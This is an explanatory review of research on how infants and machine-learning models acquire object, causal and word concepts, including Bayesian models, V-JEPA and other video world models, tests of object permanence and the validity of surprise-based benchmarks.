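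Not every experiment finds that infants look longer at improbable samples. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed infants of 8 to 11 months a ball drawn from a visible container in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the balls were that colour. Total looking time did not depend on the percentage, even though the 0% draw was impossible. In a new analysis, the time infants spent looking at particular parts of the scene did depend on how likely the draw was. They may therefore have noticed the odds without looking longer overall, but a scene can be divided in many ways, so it would be good to see the result repeated with the regions chosen in advance.

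### Predicting which object will leave

Téglás, Vul and colleagues, in *Pure reasoning in 12-month-old infants as probabilistic inference* (2011), tested whether infants can combine several kinds of information at once. Twelve-month-olds watched films of four objects, three of one type and one of another, bouncing in a container with an opening. A screen then hid the container for 0.04, 1 or 2 seconds, and one object came out.

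After the shortest delay, the infants looked longer if the object that came out had been far from the opening, since it had had little time to move. After two seconds, its earlier position no longer mattered, and they looked longer if the one-of-a-kind object came out, which should happen only about one time in four. After one second, both position and number mattered.

Téglás and colleagues compared the infants with an *ideal observer*, a program that makes the best possible predictions from given assumptions. It simulated many ways the hidden objects might move and estimated each object's chance of leaving first from how often it did so. The infants' looking times were consistent with these probabilities. This is better evidence for probabilistic reasoning than Xu and Garcia's experiment, because comparing the colours of two groups of balls would not help infants predict which object leaves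 first.

The principles that objects move continuously and do not pass through solid things were built into the ideal observer. The experiment therefore shows how infants might use these principles, but not where they get them. Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on both this model and the marbles model, outlined a way that infants might learn such principles from early sensory input. He calls the idea "very speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Babies can perform sophisticated analyses of how the physical world should behave* (2011).

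### Learning what a cause is

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Noah Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) applied the hierarchical approach to a much more abstract subject, causality itself. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. Watching them doesn't reveal whether the lamp starts the fan, the fan starts the lamp, or a hidden switch controls both. If a child turns on the lamp herself and the fan starts, she can rule out some of these possibilities. Her action is an *intervention*, meaning that it comes from outside the system. Many psychologists had assumed that children innately understand what interventions are, since they would need this to learn about particular causes.

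Goodman and colleagues tested whether an ideal learner could acquire this understanding of causality from data. They wrote eleven possible laws in a logical language. Two of these laws together define an intervention. Under the first, certain variables have no causes within the system, and under the second, each of these variables directly affects at most one other. Other laws were wrong for causality, such as the law that everything is directly connected to everything else. The learner considered 691 theories, each made of up to five laws, and observed 50 small systems of four variables. It had to work out both the right theory and the causes in each system.

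In most runs, the learner found the right theory after fewer than 30 observations of each system, usually before it had worked out most of the individual systems. After about 60, it did as well on those systems as a learner that had the right theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the *blessing of abstraction*. Observations of every system are evidence about the theory, while observations of one system provide little evidence about the causes in another. The learner needed many different systems, and it learned very slowly when the same number of observations came from only five.

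But Goodman and colleagues built a lot into the learner, including the logical language, the eleven laws (with the correct ones among them) and the assumption that causes run in one direction without loops. The learner could check every theory against the data, which no infant could do. It also had perceptual clues to which events were interventions, similar to the feeling of having done something oneself. It learned extremely slowly without these clues, but clues that identified only half of the interventions let it learn about as fast as perfect ones did.

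Goodman and colleagues call their position *minimal nativism*. They propose that learners start with powerful general abilities for representing and testing theories, along with simple, unreliable domain-specific detectors. The detectors play much the same role as Ullman's rule for finding hands, but the general abilities are far richer than anything in Munakata's networks. The simulation reduces the need to assume an innate theory of causality, but the logical language then needs an explanation. In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey of models that represent concepts as programs, Parab (2026) also asks which concepts such a language must start with.

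### Rational constructivism

Some psychologists combine these ideas with Piaget's belief that children build their own concepts. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman propose that children form intuitive theories about what causes what and revise them by Bayesian learning. Fei Xu calls her version *rational constructivism*. In *Towards a Rational Constructivist Theory of Cognitive Development* (2019), she argues that infants start with some basic representations that are not yet full concepts. They go beyond these representations through language, Bayesian learning and what she calls constructive thinking, and they seek out the evidence they need.

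Rational constructivists hold that infants start with more than Piaget thought, but that Spelke's core systems are not the fixed foundation of later knowledge. They also differ from Thelen and Smith, who explained infants' behaviour without attributing hypotheses to them.

Calling this constructivism raises a philosophical difficulty. A Bayesian learner can only choose among hypotheses in its *hypothesis space*, the set it could consider. If the concept of a lasting object has to be in that set already, the child seems to select it rather than build it. Kemp and colleagues answer that "hypothesis space" can mean either everything a learner could ever come to believe or the hypotheses it is considering now. Only the second can change, and it grows when their model introduces a new kind of thing. This answer works because any learner, including a neural network, has some limit on what it could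 learn. However, it doesn't explain how a child comes to think of a new hypothesis, which is what Piaget most wanted to explain.

### Whether Bayesian models can explain anything at all

A more common objection is that psychologists can get almost any result from a Bayesian model by choosing the right prior. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, argued that Bayes' rule does little more than tally the evidence for each hypothesis. They argued that the interesting psychology is in the hypotheses and their priors, which modellers usually supply without evidence that people have them. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, added that modellers often adjust these assumptions after seeing the data, and that simpler, non-Bayesian explanations often fit just as well.

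In *From Priors to Predictions*, Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) developed a method that automatically searches for the prior that best reproduces a person's answer to a visual puzzle. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to recolour small regions, but many people chose regions by colour instead. Do and colleagues attribute this to a prior under which only colour matters. They may be right, but a prior chosen to match one answer only redescribes that answer unless it also predicts the same person's answers to other puzzles.

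Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012). They argued that the Bayesian approach, like connectionism, is a framework for building models, so only particular models can be right or wrong. They also denied claiming that people reason optimally. The reply is reasonable, but it means that one model's good fit to infants' behaviour does little to support the framework as a whole.

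Another answer is that a hierarchical model learns the prior that critics accuse the modeller of choosing. The modeller still chooses the top level, but Kemp and colleagues report that changing its parameter λ has little effect on the general pattern of their results. This is an improvement, though choosing to describe objects by shape, colour and texture matters much more than λ.

The experiment without names supports both sides. The model made a definite prediction, which was wrong, so it can't fit just any behaviour. But the two explanations proposed for the failure, that the children were confused and that names play a special role, both came after the result. Predictions made in advance are more convincing. For example, the model implies that when teaching time is limited, children should learn the shape bias best from two examples each of many categories.

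### Putting a prior into a neural network

A neural network can acquire a prior without anyone writing it down as a list of hypotheses. Suppose a network sees marbles from millions of bags, with the proportion of white in each drawn from Beta(0.05, 0.05), and must predict each next marble. After one white marble from a new bag, it minimizes its average error by giving white a probability of 0.95. Training therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer, though it never calculates with a beta distribution. Training a network on many sampled tasks so that it learns new ones better is called *meta-learning*.

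McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did this with language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. Their prior was a probability distribution over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They repeatedly sampled a language, let a copy of the network learn from a few of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy would learn better next time. In symbols, with starting weights θ and step sizes a and b:

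φ = θ − a · ∇L(θ, first strings)

new θ = θ − b · ∇L(φ, further strings)

Here L is the prediction error, φ is the copy's weights after learning, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ would increase the error fastest. The prior ends up in the starting weights.

The trained network learned new formal languages from a few examples about as well as a Bayesian program, and it took minutes at most, while the program could take days. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on English speech to children, and it did slightly better than an identical network that started from random weights. The small gain is unsurprising, since a prior matters less when there is plenty of data.

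Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, went further by training a network on no human language. Each training sequence came from a different random program with 8 to 32 connected units. Each unit changed according to the states of a few others, by a randomly chosen rule with a little noise. Some units changed only every 2, 4 or more steps, which created patterns over longer stretches, as in real text. Eight of the units determined which of 256 symbols the program produced at each step. The network had about 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion symbols. Because every program was different, the network could predict a sequence only by inferring its pattern from the preceding symbols.

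Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Computers store text as bytes, which also have 256 possible values. Random guessing takes eight bits per byte, and better predictions take fewer. After a million bytes, about 200,000 English words, the network needed 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. Models trained on trillions of words still predict Wikipedia better, but the network had learned a great deal about six languages from the articles, though it started with no words or grammar.

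The same network predicted computer code, proteins, piano music and speech better than three standard compression methods did. It compared numbers less accurately the closer they were. After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by about a fifteenth. Infants' ability to tell numbers apart also depends on their ratio, and psychologists often treat this pattern as the mark of a dedicated number system. The network had no such system, so the pattern alone is weak evidence for one. But the causes may differ, since the network was given digits, and numbers close in size often share their first digit.

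The training data contained no natural language, but Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the resulting networks predicted real text. Some of the prior's information about language therefore came from the researchers' choices, as information about shape and colour did in the model of the shape bias. Evolution may have shaped children's priors in a similar way, by favouring those that worked.

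## Whether video models can learn about objects without built-in object concepts

Researchers can test the claim that object concepts must be innate by training neural networks on video. If a network that starts with no concept of an object learns to predict that hidden objects still exist, then this expectation can be learned, whether or not infants learn it that way. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be that particular network or its training.

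Two earlier models could not provide this test because their designers built objects into them. ADEPT (2019), which Spelke helped to develop, combined rough descriptions of objects with probabilistic physics, as Xu and Cai explain in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026). PLATO (2022) learned how objects move, but its designers supplied masks that marked which pixels belonged to each object, according to *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023). PLATO therefore did not have to work out which surfaces belong together, and neither did Munakata's network.

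### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA, a model from the technology company Meta, starts with only pixels. It learns by filling in missing parts of videos, but it does not predict the missing pixels themselves. One network, the *encoder*, turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers called a *representation*. A second network, the *predictor*, estimates the representations of the hidden patches from those of the visible ones. Training reduces this error:

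‖ p(f(visible patches)) − g(hidden patches) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The target comes from g, a copy of the encoder that sees the whole video and whose weights are a running average of the encoder's recent weights. Without a safeguard like this, the model could reach zero error by giving every patch the same representation.

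V-JEPA predicts representations instead of pixels, so its encoder can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as exactly how every leaf on a tree will flutter. A network that predicts pixels has to predict those details too. Objects are predictable, so a network trained to predict representations might come to represent them without a built-in concept of objects.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this with a version of the violation-of-expectation method. They froze the trained network, gave it the first few frames of a video and had it predict the representations of the frames that followed. They measured its "surprise" as the difference between its prediction and the encoder's representation of the actual frames. They then compared the average surprise for a possible and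 an impossible video that differed in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen came out again. The network was right if its surprise was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%.

### Results in simple scenes

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects move behind screens. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses videos of real objects. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online.

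Garrido and colleagues then compared five trained networks with 20 untrained ones on each principle. The untrained networks are a useful control because some benchmarks contain visual clues that let even an untrained network do better than chance.

| Principle | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
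| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Garrido and colleagues found no reliable gain on solidity in either benchmark that tested it, or on collisions or constant colour. InfLevel-lab's solidity test put V-JEPA at a disadvantage because it requires remembering an earlier clip, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. This limitation doesn't explain the result on GRASP, the other benchmark. Infants react to solidity violations at two and a half months, so V-JEPA did not simply learn in the same order as infants. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects rarely collide or block each other in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact.

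A network trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. However, they kept the total amount of training constant, at about 30 years of video, so this network went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. The tutorials also came from people who already had object concepts and pointed their cameras at whatever they were chopping or repairing. The kind of video mattered too, since a network trained only on short clips of people moving things scored near chance.

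The scoring also favours the model. V-JEPA's accuracy depends on how many frames it sees before it starts to predict, and for each principle on GRASP and InfLevel-lab, Garrido and colleagues reported its accuracy with the number of frames that worked best. They disclose this and say they wanted to find the best the model could do. With one fixed number of frames, its scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance.

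### Harder scenes and children's video

IntPhys 2, a later and harder benchmark, has moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to test a V-JEPA model trained on what children see. Their training data, SAYCam, is 472 hours of *egocentric video*, which means video from a head-mounted camera. Three children wore the cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Su and colleagues compared this model with three others and with the human score that the benchmark's creators had reported:

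| Who or what took the test | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from three children | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same children's video | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA, as trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of tutorials | 0.54 |
| People | – | 0.96 |

The model trained on tutorials is the one that did well on IntPhys with 128 hours of video. Whatever it had learned about simple simulated scenes barely helped it in more realistic ones. This is a serious problem for the claim that V-JEPA understands object permanence, because a child who has the concept can apply it while moving her head.

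Su and colleagues suggest that video alone may not be enough and that models may also need information about the learner's own movements, as Piaget would have expected. Their experiment doesn't establish this. All four models scored too close to chance to show whether children's video is better or worse than tutorials, and a different kind of network might learn more from the same recordings.

### The Zero-shot World Model

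Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) built such a network in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, and *zero-shot* means that it can do a task without examples of it.

During training, the network receives two frames of video, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame is divided into 1,024 patches. The network receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, about 100, and must predict the whole second frame. These patches are too few to show what everything looks like, so the network has to take the appearance of things from the first frame and use the visible patches to infer how they have moved. This *asymmetric masking* is the main inductive bias in the design.

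Aw and colleagues then extract information from the trained network in three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they do the following:

1. They perturb the input by moving one patch of the cup to a slightly different place.
2. They compare the network's predictions with and without this change, and calculate how far each pixel has moved.
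3. They aggregate the result by keeping every pixel that moved more than a set amount.

If the network has learned that cups move in one piece, the whole cup will shift and the table will stay still. Four-month-olds in Kellman and Spelke's experiment used the same cue to connect the two visible ends of a moving rod. The other tasks use the same steps with different changes and comparisons. To judge depth, for instance, Aw and colleagues have the network match the views from two side-by-side cameras and measure how far each point shifts between them.

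One version learned from BabyView, a set of 868 hours of egocentric video from 34 children, equal to about three months of waking life. It correctly picked the more distant of two points more than 90% of the time. It rivalled networks trained on human-drawn outlines at outlining objects, although the best of those networks still beat it. Another version did about as well on most tasks after learning from just 132 hours recorded by one child between 9 and 30 months old. So did a version that went through that child's recordings only once, roughly in the order they were made, which is much closer to a child's situation than seeing the same tutorials 2,000 times.

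Aw and colleagues also found that the network's performance depended on both the training and the three-step readout. The network did much worse when they hid 45% of both frames instead of 90% of one. When they kept the asymmetric masking but replaced the readout with a standard way of matching features, it performed about as well as existing self-supervised models. It was better than the two they compared it with at judging motion and depth, but worse than one of them at outlining objects.

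The evidence about physics is weaker. Aw and colleagues made a test in which a hand moves one or two objects, to see whether the network predicts that an object will hold together, fall without support or push another object. The network scored close to 100% on almost every category, while V-JEPA 2 did so only when it was trained on internet video, not on BabyView. But a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was, so the network only had to do better than predicting no change. The network was also shown where the hand would end up. The test leaves out object permanence, because two frames less than half a second apart don't give an object time to disappear and return. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and think the network would need a longer memory.

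Aw and colleagues describe their model as a form of *architectural nativism*, in which the learning machinery is innate and the concepts are learned. They count the readout programs as part of the innate machinery. This concession matters because whoever wrote the program for outlining objects already knew that an object is something that moves together, which is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. They reply that every readout needs some instruction, and that theirs contains no examples or labels. They are right, but the model still learned only part of the object concept. The network learned what moves with what, and the program specified that anything that moves together is an object. Like Ullman's rule for finding hands, the program is a small, specific starting point from which a much richer ability can develop.

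### What a model retains of a hidden object

IntPhys tests object permanence indirectly, using a model's total error over a whole video. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) directly examines what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the place where an object is hidden.

Xie and Alanwar made simple animations of a ball moving along a row and hid part of the row from the network just as the ball reached it. The predictor then filled in the hidden part. They compared its prediction with the encoder's representations of two otherwise identical versions of the scene, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished. Across 60 scenes, they counted how often the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. They also tested a ball that had stopped before it was hidden, and a ball inside a box that closed, moved along and opened again.

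The table below shows the results for the middle-sized of three versions of V-JEPA 2. The first column gives the first prediction after the ball disappeared.

| Hidden object | 0 seconds | 0.27 seconds | 0.53 seconds | 1.07 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 5% | 2% |
| No ball at any time | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

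The moving ball was gone from the prediction within 0.3 seconds, and the other two versions did no better. Even for the stationary ball, the predictor did worse than if it had copied its last input. By contrast, the five-month-olds in the drawbridge experiment had to remember a box for at least three seconds, and newly hatched chicks still chose the correct screen a minute after an object disappeared.

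A simple classifier that read the encoder's representation of the closed box could tell whether there was a ball inside with 91–100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes all the frames at once, including those in which the ball was still visible, so this result isn't evidence of memory. But it shows that the predictor had this information available and made little use of it.

Xie and Alanwar suspect that the predictor fills gaps using their surroundings at the same moment. When they also hid 90% of the surroundings, as in V-JEPA's original training, the middle-sized version retained the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two versions still lost it, so this can be only part of the explanation.

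The predictions also retained some information about the hidden ball. On a scale from 0 for the empty scene to 1 for the scene with the ball, the average prediction for a moving ball was 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after about three seconds, compared with about 0.14 when there had never been a ball. The predictor thus had a weak representation that affected one measure but not another, much like the infants in Munakata's account who look but do not reach. Xie and Alanwar say that which measure counts as permanence is a matter of choice.

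### Training a model to expect hidden objects

V-JEPA 2's failure was easy to fix. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on synthetic scenes in which balls go into boxes that later open. The model then predicted the ball in 100% of scenes where it had gone into the box, even after the box had been closed for 2.9 seconds, and almost never in scenes where it had not. High scores were expected because the training and test scenes came from the same animation program, but the model still scored 85–97% when the background was real video.

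This training gave the network a strong prior that hidden things stay where they are. Even when the final frames showed that the ball was gone, the network wrongly predicted it in at least 65% of scenes over the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. The chicks that had watched thousands of impossible reappearances also kept searching where the object had disappeared, so resistance to counterevidence does not by itself show that a prior is innate.

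Ordinary video was enough to teach part of the expectation. Xie and Alanwar trained the smallest version for another 16,000 steps on either recordings of people and robots handling things or clips from the internet. It then retained a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost stationary ones. When they included masks that began partway through a clip, the network predicted that the ball would stay where it was last seen, even if it had been moving. What a network predicts about a hidden object therefore depends heavily on which parts of the video it has to fill in during training. Xie and Alanwar don't know which change made the difference, since their training method differed from Meta's in several ways.

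In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with networks that generate video. They wrote 150 programs, many modelled on infant experiments, and used them to make 1.5 million short animations in which objects go behind screens, move inside containers or run into barriers. Their model, trained on these animations, ranked third of 14 when 20 people compared the models' answers. This result is encouraging for engineers, but it offers little evidence on whether object concepts can be learned from a child's experience. Although the network may have started with no object prior, the animations were all designed by people who understood object permanence.

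### Whether surprise scores are valid for models

The same experiments cast doubt on IntPhys as a measure of object permanence. The box training raised V-JEPA 2's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. To check whether this gain reflected learning about hidden objects, Xie and Alanwar trained the network on three other sets of animations from the same program, none of which required it to predict what was inside a box. The last column shows how often the network still predicted a moving ball after it had been hidden for 1.07 seconds.

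| Extra training | IntPhys | Hidden moving ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects that move normally | 94.3% | 88% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

A network trained on moving objects and one trained on motionless objects scored nearly the same on IntPhys, though only one of them could follow a hidden ball. Even training in a world where objects jumped about at random improved the score, perhaps because the network got used to the look of simple animations. Xie and Alanwar trained a network on film of real hands closing over coins, and it learned to predict a coin when the hand opened unless the coin had been taken out first. It got most of the test clips right, though there were only a dozen, but its score on IntPhys fell to about 30%, which is worse than guessing.

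The case against IntPhys is incomplete. The ranking of these networks changed when Xie and Alanwar used a different scoring rule. Their version of the rule that Garrido and colleagues used gave V-JEPA 2 only 70%, well below the published scores for V-JEPA models, so it is unclear how much of the problem lies in the benchmark and how much in their version of it. But a rise in the score is clearly not enough to show that a network has learned object permanence.

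Xu and Cai found another problem. The usual score averages the error over the whole picture, so it can be right for the wrong reason. They marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured the error only there. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on BabyView, they compared the two scores on 150 pairs of videos:

| | Right at the marked place | Wrong at the marked place |
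|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of them, the model seemed to detect the impossible event only because its errors were larger somewhere else in the picture. A model trained on SAYCam scored about 80% on continuity by the usual method but only 54% at the marked places. These models do poorly even when measured in the right place. By the end of training on BabyView, the two scores agreed on 89% of pairs, but the model's accuracy was still close to 50%.

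In one example, several models had a larger error for the possible event, in the area where the object was. Xu and Cai suggest this may be because the object was moving in the possible video and absent from the impossible one, and movement is hard to predict. Critics raised a similar objection to the drawbridge experiment. Tests of models need control conditions at least as much as infant studies do, because the differences in error are tiny. In Garrido and colleagues' tests of object permanence, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones.

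Dai and colleagues argue that a good test should also include strange events that have an explanation. In one of their scenes, two cubes fall behind a wall, and the wall then rises to reveal three, which is possible if one cube was there from the start. A model that only extends what it has seen will have a large error, while one that understands the scene can infer the extra cube. Infants seem to make a similar inference, since those who had seen two tall rabbits did not look longer when no rabbit appeared in the window. Few tests of video models include such cases.

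A surprise score shows that a model's errors differ between two videos, but not why. It is good evidence of an expectation about objects only if the error is in the right place, disappears in suitable controls and agrees with a more direct probe. No result on IntPhys described here meets all three conditions.

### Information that models do not use

Researchers have also looked for knowledge of objects in video generators, which make realistic videos but often let things vanish or pass through each other. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators backwards, step by step, from a real or simulated video to the random noise that would have produced it. They recorded the network's internal activity along the way, then trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether the video was physically possible.

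Classifiers using the best generator's internal activity averaged 81% accuracy on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for one version of V-JEPA 2. Classifiers using the compressed video that the generators take as input reached only 50%, so the useful information must arise inside the network. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples of possible and impossible videos, and videos from the same benchmark look much alike. Garrido and colleagues had avoided tuning their model on part of a benchmark for this reason. The generators do contain information related to physical possibility, but because the classifiers needed labelled examples to use it, their accuracy is weak evidence that the generators themselves form expectations.

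*The Flip Test* (2026), by Luo, Yu and colleagues, examined what generators do with such information. Each test uses two nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one, for example, a box rests just far enough onto a table to stay there, and in the other it is a few millimetres further out and will fall. A generator has to continue both correctly to pass. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, while a generator that always shows the same outcome would fail every time.

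The best of 11 generators succeeded on 18.3%. The generators usually failed by showing the same outcome for both pictures, which happened in 72% of real scenes and 89% of simulated ones. They were as likely to change the outcome after a shift that made no physical difference as after one that did.

The pictures contained enough information to predict the outcome. A language model that can read images changed its answer for 61% of the shifts that mattered and only 15% of those that didn't, and an AI agent that measured the pictures with its own code solved 93% of the real pairs. When Luo and colleagues told the best generator what would happen, its success rate rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the outcome rather than drawing it.

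A few millimetres is a much smaller difference than infants face in tests of support, but the three generators that Luo and colleagues examined more closely hardly responded to the box's position even at the ends of the range. The language model's success isn't evidence for learning from video alone either, because the model has also learned from a huge amount of text written by people who understand objects.

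Luo and colleagues did not test V-JEPA. Their task is also closer to the search tasks that two-year-olds fail than to a looking experiment, because a generator has to work out the outcome beforehand.

### Which expectations models have learned

Networks with no built-in object concept can learn that the parts of a visible object move together. The Zero-shot World Model learned this from one child's recordings, which is the best evidence against the claim that such an expectation has to be innate. The model still needed a short, hand-written program to turn this knowledge into outlines of objects. V-JEPA's 98% score on support suggests that a network can also learn from internet video that things fall when nothing holds them up, although that score has not been checked in the way Xu and Cai recommend.

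A video model can learn some object permanence without a built-in object prior. With the right training on ordinary video, V-JEPA 2 kept track of a moving object for more than a second after it disappeared. But it lost track of stationary objects, and the evidence comes from one kind of simple animation. No model discussed here has learned from children's video to expect a hidden object to persist for as long as five-month-olds do. The V-JEPA models trained on such video are close to chance on most tests, and the Zero-shot World Model has no memory, so it can't keep track of hidden objects.

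The models have not reliably learned that solid things block each other, or that an object inside a container moves with it, except from animations designed to teach them. Wood and colleagues proposed training artificial networks on generated patterns in a "prenatal" phase, and 3,000 training steps on animated balls and boxes are a crude example of this. Solidity is the hardest case for the view that watching is enough, because infants show signs of understanding it at two and a half months, before they can reach for things and after seeing far less than V-JEPA 2 did in its training videos.

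## Arguments over how much structure to build into a learner

Nativists conclude from infant research that children's experience is too limited to teach them their concepts, and that machines will need the same innate machinery as infants. Their opponents reply that adding computing power works better in the long run than building in knowledge, and that the human genome is too small to encode concepts. All four arguments are based on something true, but their conclusions go further than it supports.

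### The poverty-of-input argument

Linguists call the first argument the *poverty of the stimulus*. Noam Chomsky made it about grammar in the 1960s, and psychologists use a similar one for core knowledge. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, in *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self*, describe the usual case: core knowledge is too hard to learn from experience, and learning about the world would be intractable without it. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the linguistic version, which runs roughly like this:

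1. A learner has to find the correct generalisation among many possible ones.
2. The input is limited and noisy, and it fails to rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably reach the correct one anyway.
4. A general-purpose learner could not reliably do so from the same input.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to the subject.

The first three steps show only that children have some bias, as does every learner that goes beyond its data. The nativist conclusion depends on step 4. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) points out that testing this step requires a general-purpose learner that comes to favor the patterns common in human languages without any innate bias specific to language.

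*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims that a learner with little built-in structure could refute by learning a language: the strong claim that no amount of linguistic data would be enough, and the weaker claim that the data children get are not enough. Models trained on trillions of words count against the strong claim but provide little evidence about the weaker one, because children hear far fewer words.

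Neither claim settles how infants learn. Even if a concept can be learned in principle, or from a child's own input, infants may not learn it that way.

### Words and categories from a head camera

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested step 4 on word learning. The study used 61 hours of SAYCam video, about 1% of one child's waking hours between 6 and 25 months of age. The video yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

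One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance had occurred together, and less similar when they had not. In its standard form, this *contrastive* objective minimises:

−log [ exp(s(vᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, cⱼ)/τ) ]

Here vᵢ is a frame, cᵢ is the utterance paired with it, s measures their similarity, and τ sets how heavily mismatched pairs with high similarity count. The sum is over all utterances in the batch. The objective does not include the assumptions that words refer to whole objects or that different words have different meanings.

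In the test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. The test covered 22 words, and the pictures came from the same child's recordings.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| Same, with frames and utterances randomly re-paired | 26.7% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% |
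| Guessing | 25% |

This is a good result for so little data, but the model had partly learned what things looked like in one child's surroundings. When the pictures showed 64 kinds of object on a white background, as in many infant experiments, it got only 34.7% right, while CLIP got 99.4%. It also mixed up "hand" and "sand", because people mostly mentioned the child's hands when the child was playing with sand.

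General-purpose networks trained only on the images from SAYCam, without any words, learned to group pictures by the kind of object in them and, less reliably, to separate objects from their backgrounds. SAYCam's recordings of three children add up to only about 40 days of waking vision. A young child has seen perhaps a hundred times as much, and nobody knows how much that amount of video would improve the networks.

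In these experiments, the child wearing the camera decided what to look at, approach and pick up, so any biases that guide a child's attention had already shaped the video. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefits from this. Their results show that a general-purpose learner can start learning words from input that a child has selected, but not that word learning can do without special biases altogether.

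A larger test had a much worse result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of BabyView, one contrastive, like Vong's, and one that learned to generate captions. The test covered adjectives and grammar as well as nouns, and used common and rare words from each model's training data. Guessing would score 50%.

Lin and colleagues also trained the same models on similar amounts of other material and measured how closely the words in each dataset matched the pictures. Their alignment score compares the similarity between words and pictures in real pairs with the similarity in randomly re-matched pairs. It is 0 if real pairs match no better than random ones and 1 if the two sets of similarities do not overlap.

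| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive model | Caption model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, 75% re-paired | – | 61.2% | 50.9% |

The contrastive model did better with mostly wrong captions than with real speech to children. Re-pairing the captions shows that poor alignment harms learning, but alignment may not be BabyView's only problem, since its average utterance is half as long as a caption.

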